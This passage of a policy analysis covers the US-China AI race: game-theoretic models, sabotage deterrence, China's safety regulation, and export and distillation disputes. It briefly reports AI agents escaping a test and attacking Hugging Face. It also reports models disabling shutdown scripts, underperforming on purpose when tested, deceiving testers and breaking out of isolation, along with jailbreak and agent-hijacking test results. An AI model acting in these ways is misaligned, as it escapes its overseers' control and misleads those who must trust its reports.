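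In the game above, each racer adds the same amount of risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, assume instead that one racer is enough to create the whole danger. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and a faster pace of development, and one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance x of being first. Speeding up costs both countries c. Both race if

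(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If being first is worth 60 points more than being second and the slower country has a 25% chance of getting there first, the left side is 0.25 × 60 = 15, the same advantage as in the game above. If c is more than 15, neither country gains by speeding up alone, so both can safely keep to the normal pace. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival has already sped up cannot remove the danger by going slowly and may as well compete.

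The game above changes in the same way if the chance of a shock jumps to 30% as soon as one power races. With L at 100, racing alone yields −15, which is worse than the −10 from mutual restraint, so neither wants to start. But if the United States expects China to race, it does better by racing too (−30) than by holding back (−45). Either country could therefore start racing only out of fear that the other will, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

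*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument and calculates how likely disaster must be for restraint to be stable. A 10% chance is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The countries would then mainly need to reassure each other, which depends on whether they can check each other's promises. But the calculation treats a world without advanced AI as neutral, and a leader who expects AI to cure diseases or secure the country's future might value winning much more.

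Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Tan models a race already under way in which the winner takes nearly everything. A country that waits would still suffer if its rival's AI caused a catastrophe, so the harm counts equally against racing and waiting. The prospect of a bigger catastrophe therefore doesn't persuade either country to wait, and Tan expects that smaller disasters, often called warning shots, won't either. Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage, or sharing the winner's gains so that the loser is less badly off.

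Tan's result depends on the assumption that a country cannot make the world safer by waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms and assume that waiting sometimes does reduce the risk. The risk depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses lets safety research catch up, at least until its rival draws level. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable and permanent all-out racing is not. In between, either pattern can last. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

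Because the American lead is short, a pause by American companies alone would reduce the risk only briefly. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This is a problem in the present race because the leading laboratories have unreleased models.

The size of the lead also affects who wants to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that racing is most tempting when two countries are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake. They think a moratorium on superintelligence is becoming more plausible as people take the danger more seriously. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

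### Unequal losses and relative power

A shock could harm both powers and still leave one with little reason to hold back. In the original game, if a shock would mean a loss of 200 for the United States and 100 for China, the United States restrains itself and China races. Their payoffs are then −55 and −5, respectively. If both held back, their payoffs would be −20 and −10.

Chinese restraint would therefore leave China 5 points worse off and the United States 35 points better off. Washington could offer Beijing something worth between 5 and 35 points, such as a trade concession, and both would benefit. The reverse applies if China is more exposed. Unequal exposure therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but the more vulnerable country may have to offer concessions to get one. Neither government has much reason to admit that it is more vulnerable, since the other could then demand more.

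Concern for relative power is harder to overcome. Suppose that each power counts every point its rival loses as half a point gained for itself. Racing then brings it 22.5 points, 15 from its own gain and 7.5 from the rival's loss of 15. Because the shock would also hurt the rival, each power counts the added risk as a loss of only 0.05 × L, and the threshold rises from 150 to 450. A power that cared only about its lead would race however large L was.

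Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." By comparison, before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that they should accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

Relative power matters less as the damage grows, because a government that has lost control of its country gains nothing from being ahead of its rivals. It matters more in a moderate shock, such as a financial crash, that would leave rival governments in place. Politicians may therefore find it easier to agree in principle to prevent an AI takeover than to share the cost of preventing smaller disasters, which they can more easily imagine.

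### Whether joint action would help

Rivals have cooperated to reduce a shared danger before. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, and it later donated large quantities of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1966, with American money and experts. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The campaign did not require either country to give up weapons or slow its industry.

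Some cooperation on AI could likewise require few concessions. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in working with China without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests dangers that build up over time could also give countries a reason to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading.

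Reducing the damage can backfire, though, if it encourages racing. In the game with L at 200, both powers restrain themselves and each expects to lose 20. If better defenses and faster warnings halve the damage to 100, L falls below 150 and both race. A shock is then three times as likely, and each expects to lose 30. Real governments are unlikely to calculate this finely, and the example is no reason to leave hospitals unprotected. But a warning system would be worth more if an agreement also limited racing.

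Joint action can also address some causes of an AI shock better than others. Two governments can agree on how their companies contain AI agents during tests. They have less control over criminals who use open-weight models, but they can still help each other find those criminals and repair the software they attack.

### Whether leaders see the danger

American leaders have given mixed signals. Chen reports that in September President Trump called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they warned of would not happen. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted that AI needed guardrails but said that Congress would not lead on regulating its safety, and that falling behind China would threaten national security. In a poll at a Yale event the same month, 93% of respondents, who included chief executives from many industries, considered AI safety threats real.

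Chinese officials and state media talk about shared harm more readily. This is some evidence that Beijing sees the danger, but the argument also suits its interests, and the Global Times editorial uses it to attack American chip controls. Chinese specialists are more precise. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as shared dangers, and chips, computing power and export controls as matters of competition. His colleague Zhou Bo adds that people understand AI's benefits better than its possible harms, and that uncertainty about the harms can heighten fear.

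The two governments could also agree on how bad a shock would be but disagree about the odds. Suppose both put L at 200, but Washington thinks racing adds only 5 percentage points of risk while Beijing thinks it adds 10. Washington's threshold is then 15 ÷ 0.05 = 300, so it races, while Beijing holds back. Each government acts rationally by its own estimate, but Beijing's greater caution puts it at a disadvantage. Experts cannot settle the question because they disagree too. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI.

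ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem. A government that thinks only its rival's AI is dangerous has a reason to want limits on its rival, but not on itself. Even so, Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an incident channel, so they were willing to take at least a step that required little of either country.

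### Sabotage instead of agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that losing control of AI would endanger every state, but they think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that make AI dangerous. They argue that states should instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state dominance or cause a disaster. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

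A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then secretly disrupt a model's training, openly attack data centers with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. The three authors think this is already the default situation, because large data centers are hard to hide or protect. They compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

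In the game, the threat could deter racing without either government having to trust the other's promises. With L at 100, racing leaves each power only 5 points better off than restraint. If the rival had an even chance of wrecking the project, and a wrecked project meant losing more than 5 points in wasted chips and time, racing would on average be worse than restraint.

But according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side knowing what to attack and being able to stop it. The threat also becomes more dangerous as projects become better protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Texas could start a much larger war.

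Accidents are another problem. The models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so a threat meant to deter deliberate bids for dominance might not have prevented the attack. Such a threat could also make an escape more dangerous. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese data center without orders, Beijing might think a sabotage campaign had begun and strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to disguise. A government could therefore also mistake a software bug for an attack.

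The strategy combines sabotage with some cooperation. Governments would build data centers away from cities, agree not to fortify them, and explain in advance how they would escalate. They would also allow inspections, so that a rival doesn't attack a data center that is only running an ordinary chatbot. Two governments that could agree on all this could probably also agree on some limits on racing.

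### Why 2008 brought cooperation and Covid-19 did not

In 2008 the United States and China cooperated after a shared shock. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September. On 8 October the American, British, Canadian, Swedish, Swiss and eurozone central banks cut interest rates together, and China's central bank cut its rates the same day. In November China announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, then worth about $586 billion, and President George W. Bush hosted the G20's first leaders' summit. The following April the G20 promised $1.1 trillion to support the world economy.

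The 2008 financial crisis hurt both the United States and China. Millions of Americans lost their jobs, and Chinese officials estimated that about 20 million migrant workers had lost theirs as exports fell. China also owned hundreds of billions of dollars of American debt, so a deeper crisis would have reduced its savings. Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, later wrote that Russia had suggested to China that the two countries sell bonds issued by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to put pressure on Washington. Paulson wrote that China declined, but Russia denied making the proposal.

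Covid-19 harmed both the United States and China too, eventually killing more than a million Americans, but it made relations between the two countries worse. Local authorities in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who shared early warnings, and Chinese officials delayed releasing important information. In March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while Trump called it the "Chinese virus". In July the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO.

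In 2008, the steps each government took to help its own economy also helped the other's. Chinese spending on roads and railways increased demand for foreign goods, and American support for banks protected China's investments. In early 2020, by contrast, governments competed for the same masks and closed their borders to each other. The pandemic also hurt the two countries at different times. China had largely contained its first outbreak by the time the virus was spreading quickly in American cities, and China's economy grew that year while the American economy shrank.

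Blame was a bigger obstacle during the pandemic than during the financial crisis. Everyone knew that the financial crisis had begun mainly in the American mortgage market, and American officials could admit it while asking for help. In the pandemic, Chinese officials risked exposing their own mistakes if they shared more about the first Covid-19 cases, and Trump could use China's role to deflect criticism of his own response.

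An AI shock could lead governments to cooperate, as they did in 2008, or to distrust each other, as they did over Covid-19. If automated trading or an attack on banks caused a financial crash, central banks would have familiar tools and a strong reason to act together. An escaped model or an engineered virus would be more like Covid-19, because the government where it began might hide what it knew and the other might assume the worst. In 2008, governments cooperated impressively once the damage was visible, but they had failed to prevent the crisis. After a severe AI accident, cooperation that late might not be enough to recover.

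Existing contacts between the United States and China helped during the 2008 financial crisis. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had led talks with senior Chinese officials twice a year since 2006, so he knew whom to call when Lehman Brothers failed. By early 2020, the United States had cut the staff of its disease control agency in China from about 47 to 14, according to a Reuters count, so it had fewer people in Beijing who could find out about the coronavirus outbreak.

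## What China's own safety practice shows

Other governments will want to see how Beijing handles AI risks at home before they rely on its promises, even if an AI shock would hurt China as much as anyone. China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does, but its binding rules mostly control political content, and its detailed guidance on severe risks is voluntary. Chinese models have done badly in tests of their safeguards, although two Chinese developers took new precautions in 2026.

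### What the binding rules cover

China began regulating AI early. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) list rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. They think the first priority was "content security", meaning that models should not produce anything that would undermine the information environment the Communist Party manages.

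A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and must show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state. Other risks include discrimination and privacy violations. None of the 31 concerns whether a model could help someone break into a bank or build a biological weapon.

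Since September 2025, services have also had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Labels help against fraud and disinformation but don't reduce the risk from a model that can hack.

The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore test powerful agents internally without registering them. OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test in July. The United States has no national equivalent of the Chinese review, but California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports deals directly with severe risks.

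China has started to write binding rules on such risks. In October 2026 it proposed a ban on exporting AI that generates or mutates malware, along with restrictions on tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. It would control exports but not what Chinese companies build, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

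The content rules suggest that Chinese regulators can change how companies build models when they insist. CAISI, the American institute, measures censorship by asking a model questions and calculating what share of the Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with. In 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. Chinese training data may explain part of the difference. But if the government can make companies test for political content, it could probably make them test for hacking ability too.

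### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official guidance on severe risks comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It drafted version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version appeared in 2024. The second added principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The third treats AI agents and robots as separate categories.

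TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inside the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society, including loss of human control. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they recognized a test, or broke out of isolation and hacked real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of this improvement.

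These passages cover many of the same dangers as the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024, but treat them as risks to manage rather than things no system should do. TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models, an area of Chinese strength, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It criticizes closed models too, because outsiders struggle to audit them.

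However, the framework also calls innovation the first priority, and on catastrophic risks it promises only to study guidelines that countries could agree on. It lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says the framework is guidance, not compulsory law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Guidance can also become firmer. The chatbot-testing standard began as a TC260 technical document in 2024, and China made it a national standard the following year.

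### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in 2023, a group of well-connected Chinese scientists and former officials wanted China to have one. During 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. CnAISDA was set up as a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between the rival groups.

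Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA mainly as a way to represent China abroad and advise its government. Its experts include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who have both warned publicly about catastrophic risks. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one.

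CnAISDA does not test frontier models itself, though several of its members do. Some of their tests check for content that could harm China's image, and others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes hard to judge. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a risk framework with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025 and tested leading models against it, which is close to what Western institutes do.

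A foreign institute that wanted to compare methods would therefore learn more from Shanghai AI Laboratory than from CnAISDA itself, which has no secretariat. CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also unclear, so its agreement would not commit a Chinese regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that Beijing's new world AI organization, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. Framework 3.0 does name WAICO as a platform for cooperation, but its focus on developing countries would make it a poor substitute for a technical institute.

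### How Chinese companies and models compare

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which call for published safety frameworks. Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, signed in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed in 2025. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices partly from what the companies publish, so a careful company that discloses little can get a low grade.

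Tests of safeguards depend less on what developers disclose. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 and several American models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and of Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic.

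| Measure | Chinese result | American result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies on METR's list of twelve published frameworks, December 2025 | None | Nine |
| AI Safety Index grades, December 2025 | D for Z.ai and DeepSeek, D− for Alibaba | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D for xAI and Meta |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak, according to CAISI | 94% | 8% |
| Success of simple attacks on safeguards, according to Fasano and colleagues | 64% to 100% | None |

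CAISI also tested agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI is not a neutral judge, since it was assigned to assess Chinese models under President Trump's AI plan, and the commerce secretary claimed when announcing the results that "American AI dominates". R1-0528 was also a few months older than GPT-5, one of the models in the comparison. One of the four American models in the evaluation had open weights, as R1-0528 does, so openness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

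Chinese safeguards may have improved since then. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", and NIST (2026) thought the model might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so this test does not show which country's models refuse more often.

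A model that refuses to help criminals can still escape from its developer. American companies do better on every measure in the table, but American models also attacked Hugging Face and carried out most of the unsanctioned actions that AISI disclosed in August. The public knows about these incidents largely because companies and outside investigators reported them. Similar failures in Chinese laboratories could have gone unreported, so the lack of comparable reports from China is only weak evidence that its laboratories contain their models better.

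### Two Chinese releases in 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the model's weights at first, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way before. Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and let only vetted security partners use sensitive features for exploiting software flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, which could help their developers fix them.

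Much of this protection ended when Z.ai published the weights. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The delay gave defenders some time to prepare but did not reduce the model's hacking ability.

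Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself by removing cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the environments where it practiced tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The model, released in October, scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because a model good at writing code can work out a lot about breaking it.

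This is still better evidence of good faith than a promise, because Moonshot made its product worse at something security companies would pay for. Filtering is also harder to undo than training a model to refuse, since an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material. American companies more often keep the ability in a closed model and control who can use it, which Moonshot cannot do after publishing the weights.

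Moonshot's stated aim, however, is only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open model that equaled the best closed American model would meet that standard, yet it would give criminals an ability that American companies try to restrict. Moonshot announced the measures about a week after Beijing proposed its export controls, so it may have acted partly because it expected stricter rules.

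### What official statements are worth

In April 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of Chinese statements about AI risk. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In October, MIRI added a July speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

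The obvious objection is that China can make such statements without acting on them. They also make China look responsible and support its campaign for a larger role in global institutions. MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, and some of its strongest quotations come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who advises the government but does not speak for it. Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

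Statements to a domestic audience deserve more weight, because Chinese officials treat them as guides to what their superiors want. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Even these statements are ambiguous, since the official explanation of the 2024 decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not AI that escapes human control.

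The statements are reasonable evidence that Chinese leaders know about the danger, but much weaker evidence of what China would give up to reduce it.

### Promises China has kept and broken

China's record in other agreements is uneven. Under the Montreal Protocol, it reported ending production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later helped scientists trace a large part of an unexpected global rise in emissions to eastern China. China had failed to enforce its promise, but after this outside evidence emerged, Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. An AI agreement might give outsiders no comparable way to detect violations.

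China has also hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and at the World Trade Organization it has often changed a disputed rule after losing a case, although American officials complain that it finds other ways to favor its own companies. It has been less cooperative when it considered vital interests at stake. In 2016 it rejected a ruling on its claims in the South China Sea by a tribunal formed under the law of the sea treaty, which China had ratified. The United States has behaved similarly. It rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on its actions in Nicaragua, and it has never ratified the law of the sea treaty.

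### What would be stronger evidence

Safety measures are more convincing when they require sacrifice and outsiders can see them. The CAC already requires companies to test models for political content before release. It could add tests for hacking and biological misuse to that requirement, and extend those tests to models that companies use only internally. If it delayed a popular model because of such a test, that would be stronger evidence of China's commitment to safety than another speech. Chinese companies could publish frameworks specifying which test results would lead them to withhold a model's weights, and report their containment failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Beijing could also give CnAISDA, or one of its members, the staff and authority to examine models before release.

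Some of this would be easy to start. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported their results on 23 July, while there was still time to change the plan. During such an interval, Moonshot could give outside testers full access, instead of the limited access they had to Kimi K3, and agree in advance to delay the weights if the results were bad. Other governments could then see whether it kept its word.

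## Political and commercial obstacles to including China

If Moonshot offered a British or American institute full access to its next model before release, both sides would first need legal advice. The United States restricts the chips, services and technical knowledge that Chinese organizations can get, and China has started to restrict what its own companies send abroad. A short exemption would be enough to allow safety work under some of these rules, but others protect things that each government may want more than an agreement.

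### Chips, and now rented chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

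The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so a data center could serve Chinese customers with roughly 760 of them before the rule applied. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule should hinder large training runs but leave Chinese institutes enough rented computing power to test models.

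Exporters need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. Singapore is subject to the license requirement even though it tests models in the same network as the United States and signed the San Francisco Declaration, so joining an American-led group does not guarantee easy access to chips.

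Beijing wants US chip controls lifted and can make that a condition for cooperation on other issues, even though the controls don't stop officials from comparing test results. Washington has bargained over the controls before. In autumn 2025, it suspended a rule extending its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries, while China suspended new limits on rare earth exports. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Neither deal required a safety commitment in return.

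### Blacklisted partners

The blacklist itself, called the Entity List, is a more direct obstacle to sharing safety practices. American organizations generally need a license to give a listed organization any unpublished technology, however harmless. BIS added Z.ai in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later, accusing both of helping China's military. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, and the academy belongs to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. An American engineer would probably need a license to send either of them a private collection of jailbreaks, though published guidance is exempt.

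After the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical standards in meetings that Huawei attended. Some participated less, which gave Huawei more influence over the standards. In 2020 BIS wrote an exemption for standards work. It could write a similar exemption for agreed safety tests.

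### China's draft export controls

China is building its own system of technology controls. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed a list of 23 AI technologies to control. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users, or let a foreign owner take control of it.

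Besides banning exports of AI that generates malware, the draft would prohibit China's exports of models trained on the country's "core data" and of high-performance agents built for uses such as defense and critical infrastructure. According to Rong (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Nanfeng Chuang, other models would need a license if they were trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold.

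Safety is one of Beijing's aims. A commerce ministry spokesperson warned that malware-generating AI could endanger "humanity's common security" if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it, which is close to what Bessent said in May. But the controls also protect China's lead in technologies it values. Rong connects them to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

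AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use controlled models through apps and programming interfaces. A foreign institute could therefore send questions to an unreleased Chinese model over the internet. Running the model on the institute's own computers would allow deeper tests, but the developer would probably need a Chinese license for that. Even online access might not last. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

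Under the draft, companies would get near-automatic licenses for technology they export while helping to write international standards, much like the exemption the United States made after listing Huawei. If the two governments treated a shared safety test as standards work, each could use an approach it already accepts. China has also promised easier exports to members of its new AI organization, WAICO, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, but the United States is not a member.

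### Distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and used resellers known as transfer stations to get around bans on Chinese users. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

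China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It threatened to retaliate if Washington used the accusation to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, complain that the agencies gave no evidence. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, although both came out later that year. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, and the ministry's reply does not address the agencies' main complaint, which is that companies evade access bans to distill models. The agencies accept that distillation itself can be legitimate.

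Distillation hurts safety cooperation because copying and testing look similar to the developer. In both cases, a stranger sends a model many unusual questions. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. If a company mistook a Chinese safety researcher's tests for distillation, the researcher would get altered answers and might draw the wrong conclusion about the model. An agreement could address this by registering testers and capping the number of questions they send. The network of AI safety institutes needed about 6,000 prompts for its language exercise, far fewer than the millions of exchanges described in the advisory.

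### Espionage fears and closed services

OpenAI cut off Chinese developers' access to its models in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Both companies say the United States must protect its lead for national security, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety, ABC News reports. China also restricts access by blocking ChatGPT and requiring public chatbots to register. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The American institute, CAISI, is part of a civilian department, so it presumably needs an exemption to keep testing Chinese models.

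Some of the fear of spying is justified. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI computing systems. People who have not been convicted also come under suspicion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Beijing denied that the former Megaspeed executive was a spy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Huang had been the best-known business opponent of strict chip controls, and other executives may now be warier of Chinese contacts.

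From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics failed. When the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

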